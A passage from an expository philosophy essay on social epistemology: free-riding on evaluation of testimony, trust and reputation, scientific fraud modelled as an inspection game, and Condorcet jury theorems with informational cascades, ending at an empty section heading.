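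Evaluators may have motives other than getting better terms or more information. Graham and colleagues suggest that people evaluate others in order to be believed when they speak themselves, or to gain status. They cite Jean-Louis Dessalles, who argued in *Why We Talk* (2009) that people give away so much relevant information because they get a better reputation in exchange. Or people may have absorbed social norms of evaluating and informing each other, so that evaluation is "its own reward".

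These suggestions depart less from Tebben and Waterman than they may seem to, because being believed and being admired are also rewards, and they are easier to withhold than information. A hearer can pass on an evaluation without crediting the evaluator, but the evaluator cannot take admiration from a hearer who does not feel it. An exchange of evaluation for esteem may therefore survive leaks that would ruin an exchange of evaluation for information. But critics who want esteem have a reason to correct people in public and on subjects the audience cares about, since they earn very little esteem by spending an afternoon confirming that a dull figure is correct.

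Critics also need influence to begin with. Dutilh Novaes, in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, argues that trust is fundamental even when people exchange arguments, where hearers might be expected to judge only the content. If she is right, a newcomer with an excellent criticism may fail to change anyone's rules because nobody trusts the newcomer yet. The people best placed to evaluate would be those who already have good reputations, and they have less to gain from improving them.

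Tebben and Waterman replied in *The Market for Testimony: A Reply to Our Critics* (2015), published in the next issue of the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, the online journal that had published the criticism. In *Counterfeit Testimony*, Waterman and Tebben (2016) then turned to honesty, which Dogramaci had left to other research, and developed an exchange-based account of how hearers can judge whether a speaker is sincere. They aim to explain why people are fairly good in practice at trusting speakers who deserve it and doubting those who do not.

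The comparison of lies with forged money fits the free-rider problem well. A forger can get real goods for worthless paper only because most notes are genuine. A liar can get whatever people give in return for information only because most speakers are honest enough for hearers to listen. Both exploit a confidence that everyone else has to maintain. One difficulty is that hearers usually can't test a sentence the way shopkeepers can test a banknote by holding it up to the light.

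According to the chapter *Deception detection research*, experiments in communication studies have refuted the common-sense theory of how people detect lies, on which Elizabeth Fricker and other philosophers have relied. Fricker has asked whether laboratory results carry over to real life, and the chapter argues that they do. This would be a serious problem for any account on which hearers catch liars by watching them. On an exchange-based account, a hearer can instead consider what the speaker stands to gain. A stranger who gives directions to the station gains nothing by lying, but a car dealer describing an engine might gain a lot. Judging this way requires no skill at reading faces, although it misses people who lie for reasons the hearer does not know about.

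### Does pressure leave people with reasons?

Tebben and Waterman's other objection, about alienation, would remain even if everyone evaluated everyone else without being paid. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Criticism can change any of a person's belief-forming rules, including the most basic.
2. A change of rules is rational only if the person recognises a good reason for it.
3. People can recognise reasons only by using the rules they already have.
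4. So to move rationally from one basic set of rules to another, a person would have to find, by using the old set, a reason to reject the old set.
5. A basic set of rules cannot undermine itself in this way.
6. So nobody changes basic rules rationally, and criticism that makes someone change them acts as a mere cause.
7. A person who acquires rules through a mere cause is alienated from them, which means following them without having a reason to.
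8. Rules from which a person is alienated give that person no reasons for belief, and no reasons to believe other people who follow the same rules.

Everyone in Dogramaci's community is constantly under pressure from everyone else, so the alienation could spread to all of them. They would then accept each other's testimony without having a reason to.

Dogramaci agrees with the conclusion in step 6. Graham and colleagues challenge the move from step 7 to step 8 with the case of Barney, who switched rules only because Abigail disapproved of his old ones. They support their reply with Dogramaci's own assumption that people rationally believe their current rules to be reliable. That assumption applies wherever the rules came from, even if the source was natural selection or a random accident.

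They are right that the inference fails. Tebben and Waterman's readers, like Barney and everyone else, got their first rules as infants, without an argument. If a rule needed a rational origin before it could give anyone reasons, nobody would have reasons.

Even so, the origin of a rule can matter. Suppose Barney finds out that he would have adopted any rule Abigail pressed on him, and that she picked hers by tossing a coin. This is at least some evidence that the rule may be unreliable, and so a possible defeater for his beliefs. He could answer it by checking how the rule has performed. If he instead learns that Abigail's rules have a long record of success, he should become more confident in the rules he got from her. Pressure alone doesn't weaken his reasons, but what he knows about the people applying it can strengthen or weaken them.

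Tebben and Waterman want the market to solve this problem as well as the free-rider problem. They say that combining it with an amended version of Dogramaci's view gives people a reason to trust testimony. A hearer who knows that a speaker wants to keep trading does have such a reason, and it would satisfy a reductionist, who thinks that hearers need positive evidence that a speaker is reliable. Its main use is to help a hearer understand why a particular speaker would bother to be accurate, and Barney doesn't need it to escape alienation.

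### Trust as an obligation, and as a gift

Other philosophers think a market is the wrong model. Paul Faulkner starts from what he calls the problem of cooperation, which he summarises in his opening piece for *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, 2012). Speakers want to influence people and hearers want to be informed, and there is no general reason for these aims to coincide. Hearers therefore need a specific reason to believe a specific statement. Faulkner thinks trusting the speaker can itself provide that reason, if the hearer does not merely predict what the speaker will do but also expects something of the speaker and would resent being let down.

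Tanesini (2020), in *The gift of testimony*, explains that Faulkner sees two social norms in testimony. Speakers ought to tell the truth informatively because their hearers depend on them for it, and hearers ought to presume that speakers are doing so for that reason. People enforce both norms by resenting those who break them. In one of her examples, two strangers are waiting on standby for an overbooked ferry. One falsely tells the other that the ticket officer wants them back in an hour, and when the second passenger returns, all the places have gone. The passenger feels betrayed, which is more than one would feel after misjudging a deal.

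Faulkner follows Bernard Williams in thinking that self-interest alone cannot keep people honest for long, since there will always be occasions when lying is to their advantage. This is a fair criticism of the market, at least for strangers who will not meet again and know nothing of each other's past. The liar at the ferry has no future trade to lose, but that would not matter to someone who cared that the other passenger needed the truth.

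However, people who follow a norm of honesty can still say false things. Tanesini changes the ferry example so that the first passenger sincerely repeats what the ticket officer said, but the officer was wrong and the places have still gone. Faulkner's norm requires speakers to be competent as well as sincere, which moves some of the checking from hearers to speakers. But a speaker who trusts others, as the norm also demands, will repeat what they say without checking it.

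In the same symposium, Guy Longworth raises a related doubt. He discusses Kant's example of a doctor who must treat a patient in danger, does not recognise the illness, and judges it to be consumption for lack of a better idea. The doctor's need to act explains why the doctor settles on a diagnosis but is no evidence that it is right. A hearer who trusts a speaker because they need an answer seems to be in a similar position. As Longworth reads him, Faulkner replies that trust makes it reasonable to accept the statement but is not meant to be the evidence for it. The hearer instead benefits from whatever evidence the speaker had. This is a coherent account of how one person can learn from another, but it gives the hearer no protection if the speaker had no good evidence.

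Norms of trust can even make evaluation harder. Tanesini describes a party guest who tells a stranger that there are no cold beers left in the fridge, and is insulted when the stranger immediately goes to look. If offending people adds 1 to the cost of evaluating in the community of 20, evaluators will need a reward of more than 2.5. She notes that the offence disappears when the hearer has a good reason for doubt, or when the speaker was talking to someone else. She also notes that norms vary by setting, and that academics are supposed to read each other's work sceptically. A community can therefore make checking easier by making it routine, so that nobody takes it as a comment on their character.

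Peter Graham's approach suits this kind of case better than Faulkner's. In *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms*, Graham describes epistemic norms as governing what people ought to say, do or think to promote true belief and avoid error. He and David Henderson regard some of these norms as social norms. Social norms exist because members of a community expect certain conduct from each other, and they can differ between cultures and periods. On Cristina Bicchieri's analysis, people follow a social norm provided they believe that others follow it and expect them to do the same.

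Such a norm could require members to evaluate as well as to trust. In the community of 20, it would work if a member who kept quiet felt enough shame, or attracted enough disapproval, to outweigh the 1.5 saved. Because people follow the norm only if others do, there would be two stable outcomes, one in which everybody evaluates and one in which nobody does. This explains how neighbouring offices with similar staff could have very different habits, but not how a careless office becomes a careful one. Someone would also have to disapprove of members who never criticise anyone, and those members are hard to spot because letting a mistake pass looks much the same as not noticing it.

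Tanesini accepts that testimony depends on norms of trust and trustworthiness but denies that these norms are usually orders. People are usually grateful when a stranger sees them struggling with a map and gives directions, and they are not normally grateful for what they were owed. She concludes that telling is more like offering a gift than like selling or promising. A gift encourages a return but does not require one, and she argues that people who think of information as a gift have an incentive to share it and to acquire more to share.

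People plausibly have an incentive to share information, because thanks are pleasant to receive and easy to give. Their incentive to acquire good information is weaker, because they are thanked before anyone has tested what they said. Someone who asks for directions says thank you before walking off, and would say it just as warmly if the directions were wrong. To reward accuracy, hearers would have to remember who had misled them and tell others.

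### Reputation as a record of earlier checks

Reputations form when people remember and tell others. Jarczewski (2025), in *Wiser Together*, defines epistemic reputation as the standing that people, groups and institutions have in a community because of how it perceives them as sources of knowledge. He compares it to metro signs. Passengers will get lost if they cannot tell which platform is which, even if the lines are well planned and the trains punctual. Similarly, a society may have plenty of experts but make little use of them because nobody can tell who they are.

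Alvin Goldman listed five things a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people who assess experts, signs of bias, and past record. Jarczewski argues that a layperson does not have to collect all this alone, because reputation often conveys much of it. For example, someone with a question about Catalan Romanesque reliquaries asks Thomas, because friends say that he has a doctorate in art history and has answered such questions well before. Reputation also helps with ordinary matters. To find out how a friend in hospital is doing, it makes sense to ask Kate, who is known to be prudent, before Matt, who is known to exaggerate.

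Jarczewski treats reputation as *second-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how good other evidence is. He claims only that it is reliable enough to count, and that other evidence can outweigh it. Reputation can exaggerate the authority of people from privileged groups and overlook experts from oppressed groups and unknown newcomers.

Reputation seems to give a more realistic account than the market of why hearers are justified in trusting people. A hearer can know that Kate is careful without knowing what she gains from it. Reputation also applies to people who do not share the community's rules, such as Norman the clairvoyant. A person can have a reputation for both honesty and care, whereas shared rules guarantee neither.

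But most of what people know about reputations is testimony. The person asking about reliquaries has not read Thomas's thesis and is relying on friends, who may be relying on other friends. Jarczewski says that society has already recognised experts on the individual's behalf. But some particular person must have compared Thomas's answers with the reliquaries and told others the result. If they had kept the result to themselves, they would have saved some trouble and lost nothing. A good record of who is reliable is a public good, like the confirmed date of a deadline, and people have the same reasons to leave the checking to others.

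Reputation can also help to pay for evaluation, if people expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that the 20 members meet repeatedly, that all of them evaluate each time, and that they will all stop for good if anyone fails to. A member who shirks saves 1.5 now and loses 8 at every later meeting. If the chance of another meeting is always p, the expected number of later meetings is p/(1 − p), so shirking does not pay when

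8 × p/(1 − p) > 1.5,

which is true when p is above about 16%. This looks like an easy condition to meet, and it may be one reason why small groups of colleagues often correct each other without any formal arrangement. However, the calculation assumes that everyone will notice if a single member keeps quiet, and that 19 people will give up something valuable to punish one. Neither is likely in a large community. Tanesini makes a similar point about large, loosely connected groups, whose members may have no reason to expect to meet the same person twice.

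A community could target its punishment better by marking down only the careless member, so that others stop relying on that person's word. This requires members to recognise careless work. Kate's friends can do this, because they visit the hospital too and find out whether she was right, but it is much harder for a biologist to judge a co-author's statistics.

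## Research teams whose members cannot check one another

Members of a research team often have such different training that they could not judge each other's work even if they had the time. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) discusses an extreme case, a particle physics paper of three and a half pages with 99 authors.

The physicists wanted to know how readily photons, the particles of light, produce charmed particles when they hit hydrogen. Charmed particles contain a type of quark called charm and decay almost at once. The team made very high-energy photons by bouncing laser light off an electron beam at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. They sent these photons into a chamber of hydrogen, where charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and photographed the trails. The team found 47 charm events, dropped ten that failed further tests, and calculated its result from the other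 37.

William Bugg, one of the authors, explained to Hardwig how the team had divided the work. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split by location into five groups, which went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events. One group, with 40 physicists and technicians, analysed about a third of the data in about 60 person-years. If the others worked at the same pace, the analysis took about 180 person-years and the whole experiment about 280.

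Nobody lives that long, and Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. Expertise was another obstacle. All 99 authors were experimentalists, and none of them could have revised the theory that gave the experiment much of its purpose. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither theorists nor experimentalists could have built the equipment. Many of the authors would not even have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. The few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team met to argue about the methods of analysis. In a meeting like that, the team can catch a bad argument, but it is much less likely to discover that a group measured its photographs carelessly, because someone else would have to go back to the photographs.

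### Knowing without having the evidence

Hardwig thinks that an author can rationally believe the result all the same. He relies on this principle:

If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, then B has good reasons to believe p.

Here A might be a physicist who measured the tracks, B a co-author in another country, and p the claim that a certain event was genuine. B's reasons for believing p concern A's training and care. Hardwig denies that these reasons are evidence for p, because the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it, and because a chain of people who rely on each other has to end with someone who has looked at the tracks. He is clearly right about the chain, but a good meteorologist's forecast gives a listener reason to expect rain, and most people would call that evidence. Hardwig says that most of his argument still holds if readers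 grant only that B's reasons depend on A's.

Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that the matching principle for knowledge is almost trivial, because nobody can know something false, so if B knows that A knows p, B can deduce p. Explaining how B could know that A knows p is harder. Kappel suggests that members of a large project usually have no evidence that anyone has done their part badly, but also lack sufficient evidence that everyone has done it properly. He thinks they can still know the result if they are disposed to believe the right sources and to stop believing them when they meet signs of error. This condition is demanding in a subject they do not understand, because they may not recognise those signs.

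Hardwig ends with a dilemma. Suppose A and B each know one premise. C draws a conclusion from A's premise, D combines C's conclusion with B's premise to reach p, and E hears p from D. None of the five has all the evidence. If anyone knows p, either D and E know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p, or only the group knows it. The first answer gives up the old idea that knowing something requires having the evidence for it, while the second keeps that idea but denies that the knower has to be a person. Hardwig suspects the second is easier to accept, though he leaves the choice to his readers.

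How physicists behave gives some support to the second answer. Miller and Freiman report in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* that Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, argued that people there trust "the experiment", including its equipment and procedures, more than they trust individual experimenters. But a group's knowledge depends on its members' work just as vicarious knowledge does. If a result needs 20 separate contributions, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Large teams therefore need very reliable members, and it is not obvious what keeps them reliable.

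### Does honesty pay?

In 1987, Michel Blais proposed that self-interest can keep researchers honest when they cannot check one another. As Miller and Freiman describe it, he treated two researchers who report results to each other as players in a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Reporting truthfully counts as cooperating. A player who follows *tit for tat* cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move, so a researcher who gives a false report gets one back the next time. Blais argued that this policy of rewarding reliable colleagues and punishing unreliable ones is stable, and that it may explain how scientists manage to collaborate.

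Hardwig replied in 1991. By Kappel's account, he objected that the threat may not work, because cheating may be discovered too rarely and researchers may deal with each other too few times. He also thought that institutions often punish fraud weakly or not at all. He concluded that scientists cannot avoid trusting one another, and that this includes trusting each other's character.

An invented example shows how much the two objections matter. Suppose that an honest report earns a scientist 3 in each collaboration and a false one earns 5. A partner who catches a false report never works with that scientist again, which is harsher than tit for tat. If each collaboration has an 80% chance of leading to another, the scientist can expect four more, worth 12. A lie gains 2 and puts 12 at risk, so honesty is the better choice if the partner catches more than one lie in six. If the chance of another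 collaboration is only 50%, the scientist can expect one more, worth 3, and the partner has to catch more than two lies in three.

Kennedy (2024) writes that people who have investigated scientific fraud consistently believe that much more of it goes undetected than comes to light, and that replication and peer review are generally poor at detecting or deterring it. Karen Frost-Arnold (2013) writes that some requests for information happen only once, and that graduate students trust their professors even though they can hardly retaliate against one who misleads them.

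Frost-Arnold's own explanation is moral. In her dissertation, *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (2008), she argues that people who trust a colleague think their relationship obliges the colleague to act as expected, which is why they feel betrayed if the colleague does not. Scientists need this kind of trust to share their own work as well as to rely on a colleague's, because a colleague who hears about unpublished work could steal it. Rolin's *Scientific Community* (2017) likewise treats scientists' responsibilities to each other as moral duties, arguing that neither self-interest nor personal curiosity can always explain why people fulfil them.

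Good character is probably a large part of what keeps scientists honest, since most could get away with more than they do. But a team that depends on its members' character needs some idea of what each member is like.

### What scientists know about each other

Elizabeth Fricker thinks that scientists do have a good idea of whether their colleagues can be trusted. They know many of them personally, know what positions they hold, and know that their profession expects them to be competent and truthful. This is a reductionist answer to Hardwig, because it bases trust on evidence about the speaker. Jonathan Adler adds that a hearer who waits will usually get confirmation of a report from other people.

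Researchers who have watched scientists at work have seen them gather such evidence. Miller and Freiman describe Susann Wagenknecht's observational study of an interdisciplinary team. Its members asked each other to clarify their work and judged one another by the answers, and they also considered where people worked and published. Harry Collins found that experimenters who doubted a published result came to trust it only after personal contact persuaded them that their peers had the practical skill to do the experiment.

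Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, defends Hardwig by asking whether evidence of this kind is good enough for knowledge. His main example is the 1919 eclipse expedition, after which Arthur Eddington announced that starlight bends around the sun as Einstein had predicted. Miller accepts a historical account that Eddington, who favoured Einstein, threw out 18 photographic plates from Brazil without a scientific reason, and that the results would have supported Newton if he had kept them. A newspaper reader called Hyde sees the headline about Einstein's triumph and believes the theory. Miller then imagines another world in which the astronomers did everything properly and a reader called Jekyll sees the same headline. According to Miller, Jekyll knows that the theory is correct and Hyde does not, although they read the same words and reasoned in the same way. The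 difference must therefore lie in the astronomers' evidence.

Fellow scientists could not judge the figures much better than Hyde could. At the meeting where Eddington spoke, the president of the Royal Society said that the audience would find it difficult to weigh the figures fully, but that Eddington and the Astronomer Royal had studied them carefully. Daniel Kennefick disputes the story about the plates and argues that there was a scientific reason to exclude them. Miller finds this argument speculative and says he does not need the example anyway, because similar cases are common.

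For this he cites an anonymous survey of about 3,200 scientists, published in *Nature* in 2005. Only 0.3% admitted to falsifying data, but 6% admitted to failing to present data that contradicted their own earlier research, and 15.5% to dropping observations on a gut feeling that they were inaccurate. These are percentages of scientists, not papers, so the share of published results with such problems could be much lower. Still, they suggest that a colleague with a good job and a friendly manner may have done something the others would object to.

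Miller argues that reputation can even make matters worse, because respected scientists are less likely to be checked and so are more tempted to make claims they cannot support. He also doubts that further confirmations solve the problem, since they often go back to the same source. He borrows Wittgenstein's comparison to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Large clinical trials and particle experiments may be too expensive for anyone to repeat, so later reports that seem to confirm them may all derive from a single study.

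One could resist Miller's conclusion about knowledge by denying that Jekyll knows. If the astronomers would have announced the same result without good evidence, perhaps Jekyll was just lucky. Miller answers that we would then have to give up much of what we think we know from experts. That loss seems less serious than he suggests, because people could still believe experts and act on what they say while admitting that this isn't knowledge. However, Miller's point about evidence holds whether or not Jekyll knows. The signs that colleagues use to judge each other look much the same whether the work is sound or not, and only someone who examines the work can find out.

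### An inspection game

Bruner (2013), in *Policing Epistemic Communities*, models scientists who do research and may also investigate their peers' findings. He finds that such policing can often keep honesty at a high level.

A simpler model, the *inspection game*, helps explain what such policing depends on. The version below uses invented numbers and is not Bruner's. An author either does honest work or fabricates a result, and a reader either investigates the paper or does not. Investigating lowers the reader's payoff by 1, and exposing a fraud raises it by 10 through credit from other scientists. An undetected fraud raises the author's payoff by 4 compared with honest work, and exposure lowers it by 16.

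Let f be the share of papers that are fraudulent. Investigating is worth 10f − 1 on average, and not investigating is worth 0. If f were above 10%, every reader would investigate and fraud would not pay. If it were below 10%, no reader would investigate and every author would do better by cheating. So in equilibrium readers must be indifferent, which means that

10f = 1, or f = 10%.

Authors must also be indifferent between fraud and honest work. If readers investigate a share i of papers, fraud is worth 4 × (1 − i) − 16 × i to an author, and honest work is worth 0. The two are equal when i is 4/20, or 20%.

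The penalty affects only how often readers investigate. If it rises to 36, fraud becomes unattractive at first, so readers have less reason to investigate, and they cut back until fraud is worth as much as honesty again. That happens when i is 4/40, or 10%. The fraud rate is still 10%, because it depends only on the reader's cost and reward:

| Change | Fraudulent papers | Papers investigated | Papers with undetected fraud |
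|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Penalty raised from 16 to 36 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Cost of investigating halved | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Reward for exposure doubled | 5% | 20% | 4% |

The harsher penalty leaves slightly more undetected fraud in the literature. Easier checking and larger rewards both reduce fraud, because readers are then willing to investigate even when fraud is rarer.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. Readers have to know roughly how common fraud is and respond to it, whereas in practice a new penalty might deter people for years before readers began checking less. Every investigation of a fraud also has to uncover it, and if only half did, the equilibrium rate would double to 20%. Finally, the reader has to be free to decide each time whether to investigate. If a journal instead committed itself to investigating a random 25% of papers, fraud would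 be worth 4 × 0.75 − 16 × 0.25 = −1 and nobody would commit it. Harsher penalties would then be useful, because the journal could deter fraud with fewer investigations. But those investigations would hardly ever find anything, so the journal would be tempted to stop.

The model also leaves out character, which Hardwig thought essential. Suppose half of all authors would never cheat. The other half then cheat 20% of the time, and the overall rate is still 10%, because readers investigate less when more authors are honest. Character lowers the rate only if more than 90% of authors are incorruptible. If 98% are, readers have no reason to investigate at all, and the remaining 2% always cheat without being caught. Most scientists would probably accept that arrangement, as long as they could tell if the share of cheats rose from 2% to 8%.

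### When every reader can leave it to another

A published paper usually has many readers, and all of them benefit if one exposes a fraud. Verbeck (2018), in *The Inspection Game in Science*, therefore treats checking as a public good and finds that undetected bad research can increase with the number of interested readers. An author might even commit more fraud to attract more readers, since each reader will then be more inclined to leave the checking to others.

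The numbers above can illustrate the first of these effects. Suppose that exposing fraud no longer earns credit, but saves each reader a loss of 10 from relying on a fraudulent paper, whoever exposes it. A reader's check then matters only if nobody else checks. With one reader, the fraud rate is still 10%. With ten readers who choose independently, it rises to about 12.2%, and undetected fraud rises from 8% to 9.8% of papers. Raising the penalty to 36 now does reduce fraud, to about 11%, but undetected fraud stays just under 10% because readers check less.

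In *Above a Swamp*, Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia (2015) also allow scientists to free ride on each other's verification, and some low-quality research remains in every equilibrium of their basic model. It would be better to credit whoever does the checking, as in the first version of the game, but science does not seem to reward checking very well. In the survey that Miller cites, 12.5% of scientists admitted to having overlooked other people's use of flawed data or questionable interpretations. They had already noticed the problem, so the effort of finding it cannot have stopped them.

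Some reformers want to reward replication with grants, badges or awards. Desmond argues in *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust* that this cannot justify scientists in trusting each other by default if everyone is known to care only about credit. The original author gets the most credit from a successful replication, less from an inconclusive one, slightly less again if nobody attempts one, and the least from a failed one. Authors can therefore seek credit by making their claims more accurate or by making them harder to test.

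Suppose, for illustration, that a successful replication is worth 10 to a claim's author, an inconclusive one 4, no attempt 1 and a failed one −10. A claim that is as likely to fail as to succeed in a clear test is worth 0 on average. If the author bases the same claim on data so complicated that 80% of replications are inconclusive, and the rest divide equally between success and failure, it is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average. More money for replication would make this evasion more attractive compared with the clear claim, as long as the money made replication more likely.

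A rule that authors must publish their data and analysis makes every later check easier and leaves less room for vagueness. Gall and Maniadis (2017) found in a formal model that deterring minor questionable practices also reduces outright fabrication, while government audits aimed at pure fraud can backfire. Their result favours transparency rules over policing fraud, although publishing data does not help much if nobody opens the files.

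### A supervisor who stopped looking

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, quotes a senior scientist who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory had made up apparently groundbreaking data. She had already been promoting the findings to other people. Although she had access to his original data and the best reason to check them, she stopped looking at them after seeing his exciting first results because she "wanted to believe" the findings were real.

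The inspection game explains part of this. She had no reason to think John dishonest, and with a low estimate of f, even an easy check looks like a waste of time. But the excitement should have made her look harder, since fabrication is most rewarding when the result is important. The game is also wrong about her reward, because instead of earning 10 in credit for exposing John, she lost a discovery, felt humiliated and thought she deserved to. A rival laboratory would have had much more to gain from exposing him but could not see his notebooks. Collaborators are often the people who can check most easily and who lose the most if they find something wrong.

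Outsiders may not be able to do the checking that team members cannot. Desmond mentions the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, whose repeated fabrications passed peer review, and notes that reviewers cannot always detect invented data from a manuscript alone. Gelman (2023), in *How Academic Fraudsters Get Away With It*, warns that cheats will keep succeeding if scholars ignore the cheating. One could reduce the supervisor's conflict of interest by having someone in another group look at the raw data before she announces anything, when an error would still do her little harm. This might take a few days per paper, and that person would need some reward.

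### Relying on colleagues without trusting them

John's supervisor wrote that she had thought of research as a sacred trust, but Machery argues that science does not need trust. On his definition, to trust scientists is to believe that they have good reasons for what they report, and to act on that belief. To *rely* on them is to assume only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies on hitters in this sense. Even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed, so the manager does not assume that a hitter will hit the ball, but still puts the best ones on the team. A lost hiker may also follow directions from someone who is unsure of the way, and ask again on meeting someone else.

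Machery claims that scientists could collaborate without trusting each other, though he does not deny that they usually do trust each other. They would choose colleagues by reliable signs of competence and good intentions, act on what those colleagues report, and suspend judgement about whether it is well supported. Research would therefore not have to stop if it turned out that scientists often have no right to trust each other.

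This answers Hardwig's claim that there is no alternative to trust, but it is less successful as a substitute for checking. A manager sees every swing, and a batting average is a public record of success and failure. Nobody keeps such a record for a physicist who measures bubble tracks, and Miller thinks the available signs, such as a good post or reputation, can mislead. John was certainly competent enough to produce convincing data, so reliance would not have protected his supervisor unless she had better signs of his intentions than the ones she trusted.

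Relying on the result without believing it might still have changed what she did next. Someone who believes a result has no reason to look at it again, but someone who thinks only that it may be right has a reason to get a second opinion before announcing it. The 99 physicists could have done this by giving some of the photographs to two groups and comparing their measurements. That takes more work, and it helps only if the two groups do not make the same mistakes.

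## Juries and committees whose members copy the majority

If two groups of physicists measure the same photographs and get the same figures, their agreement is stronger evidence when neither group knew the other's result. In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet showed why independence also matters when people vote on a question with two possible answers. His *jury theorem* says that the majority of a large group will almost always be right if each member judges independently and is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But anyone who understands the theorem has a reason to follow the majority instead of judging for themselves, and the theorem no longer applies if people do that.

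### When a majority is reliable

Suppose a jury has to decide whether a driver went through a red light. List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, give three conditions for Condorcet's theorem:

1. Each juror has the same chance, p, of judging correctly, and p is above 50% whether or not the driver is guilty.
2. The judgements are *independent*. Given what the driver actually did, one juror's being right or wrong does not change the chance that another is.
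3. Each juror votes for what they privately judge to be true.

If these conditions hold, the majority of three or any larger odd number of jurors is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, for example, three jurors are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 jurors and about 98% with 101.

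Real juries often violate the second condition even when no juror copies another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but jurors still hear the same witnesses and sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence may be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the main witness lies convincingly in a quarter of cases. Each juror is right 70% of the time when the witness is honest and 30% of the time when the witness lies. That still makes each juror right 60% of the time overall, but large juries do much worse than before:

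| Jurors | Majority right, independent jurors | Majority right, shared witness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

A jury of a million would also be right 75% of the time, because it would believe the witness every time.

If honest and lying witnesses are considered separately, the jurors' mistakes are unrelated within each kind of case, but the theorem still doesn't apply. When the witness lies, jurors are right only 30% of the time, so the first condition fails instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It favors theorems with weaker conditions, under which larger groups do better but never become infallible, as in the right-hand column.

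### Talking first and voting afterwards

List and Pettit ask what happens when jurors learn the theorem. They take the question from Karl Popper, who noted that a theory about society can stop being true because people learn about it. Their answer depends on what the jurors can see and what they want.

Copying the majority is least worrying when jurors discuss the case before voting and honestly tell each other what they privately think. If a jury of 11 splits seven to four, each of the four should conclude that the larger group is more likely to be right, so they switch sides and the jury votes unanimously. The votes are no longer independent, but this does no harm, because the verdict is the one most jurors originally favoured and is still right 75% of the time.

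The unanimous verdict leaves out only the size of the original majority. If guilt and innocence were equally likely to begin with, a private split of six to five for guilt makes it 60% likely that the driver is guilty, while eleven to nil makes it 99% likely. Once the minority has switched, the vote is unanimous in both cases. Someone outside the jury room knows only that most of the jurors favoured the verdict at first, which makes it 75% likely to be right. This could matter to a judge deciding how seriously to take an appeal.

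The jurors must also be honest in the discussion, and List and Pettit do not expect rational people always to be honest. If the jurors start with different expectations, not all of them will switch. A juror who began almost certain that the driver was innocent may reasonably remain unconvinced by seven colleagues.

### What a copied vote is worth

Jurors can free-ride when they see other people's votes before giving their own judgement. If a jury votes by a show of hands, a juror who wants a good personal record of being right can easily improve it by looking round the room before voting. People may also copy the majority for unselfish reasons, as when a scientist follows most colleagues on a question in order to teach students the truth.

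List and Pettit show what such a vote contributes by measuring how strongly a piece of evidence E supports a hypothesis H:

support = log( Pr(E if H is true) / Pr(E if H is false) ).

If H is that the driver is guilty, a juror who judges independently votes "guilty" with probability p if H is true and 1 − p if it is false. The vote therefore gives H a support of

log( p / (1 − p) ).

Each independent vote from a member who is right with probability p adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the support for its side, which is log 1.5, or about 0.41, when p = 0.6. The hundredth independent vote adds as much as the first. Votes on opposite sides cancel out, so a lead of m votes gives a support of m × log(p/(1 − p)).

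A juror who always votes with the majority adds no evidence. Once the others have voted, that juror's vote is equally likely whether the driver is guilty or innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Yet the copied vote looks like any other. Suppose 11 jurors vote seven to four for guilt, but one of the seven copied the majority. The apparent lead of three votes would make guilt 77% likely, but without the copied vote the lead is two, which makes guilt 69% likely.

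One copier does little damage, but everyone has the same temptation to copy. Imagine that 101 jurors, each right 60% of the time, vote aloud one after another. The first has nobody to follow, and the second may as well vote independently too, since the first is no more reliable. If these two agree, the third juror follows them, and if they disagree, the third breaks the tie. Everyone after that follows the majority so far. The final verdict is therefore always the one that most of the first three jurors privately favoured, so 101 jurors are right 64.8% of the time, no more often than three. If the first two agree, the vote is unanimous. Someone who thought all the votes were independent would then be practically certain of the verdict, although it has only a 69% chance of being right.

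When people each follow those before them and so add no information of their own, economists call it an *informational cascade*. List and Pettit give an example in which the outcome depends on who speaks first. Six of ten jurors privately have the right answer and four have the wrong one. All ten vote for the right answer if three of the six speak first, but for the wrong one if three of the four do.

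This jury follows the majority a little too readily. Suppose the first three votes split two to one and the fourth juror privately agrees with the minority. A juror who weighed the evidence by the rules of probability would count two judgements on each side and be indifferent. If jurors in this position always vote for their own view, a cascade begins only once one side leads by two independent judgements. The final verdict is then right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, slightly better than 64.8%. But the verdict still depends on fewer than four of the 101 private judgements on average.

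### Is copying always the better choice?

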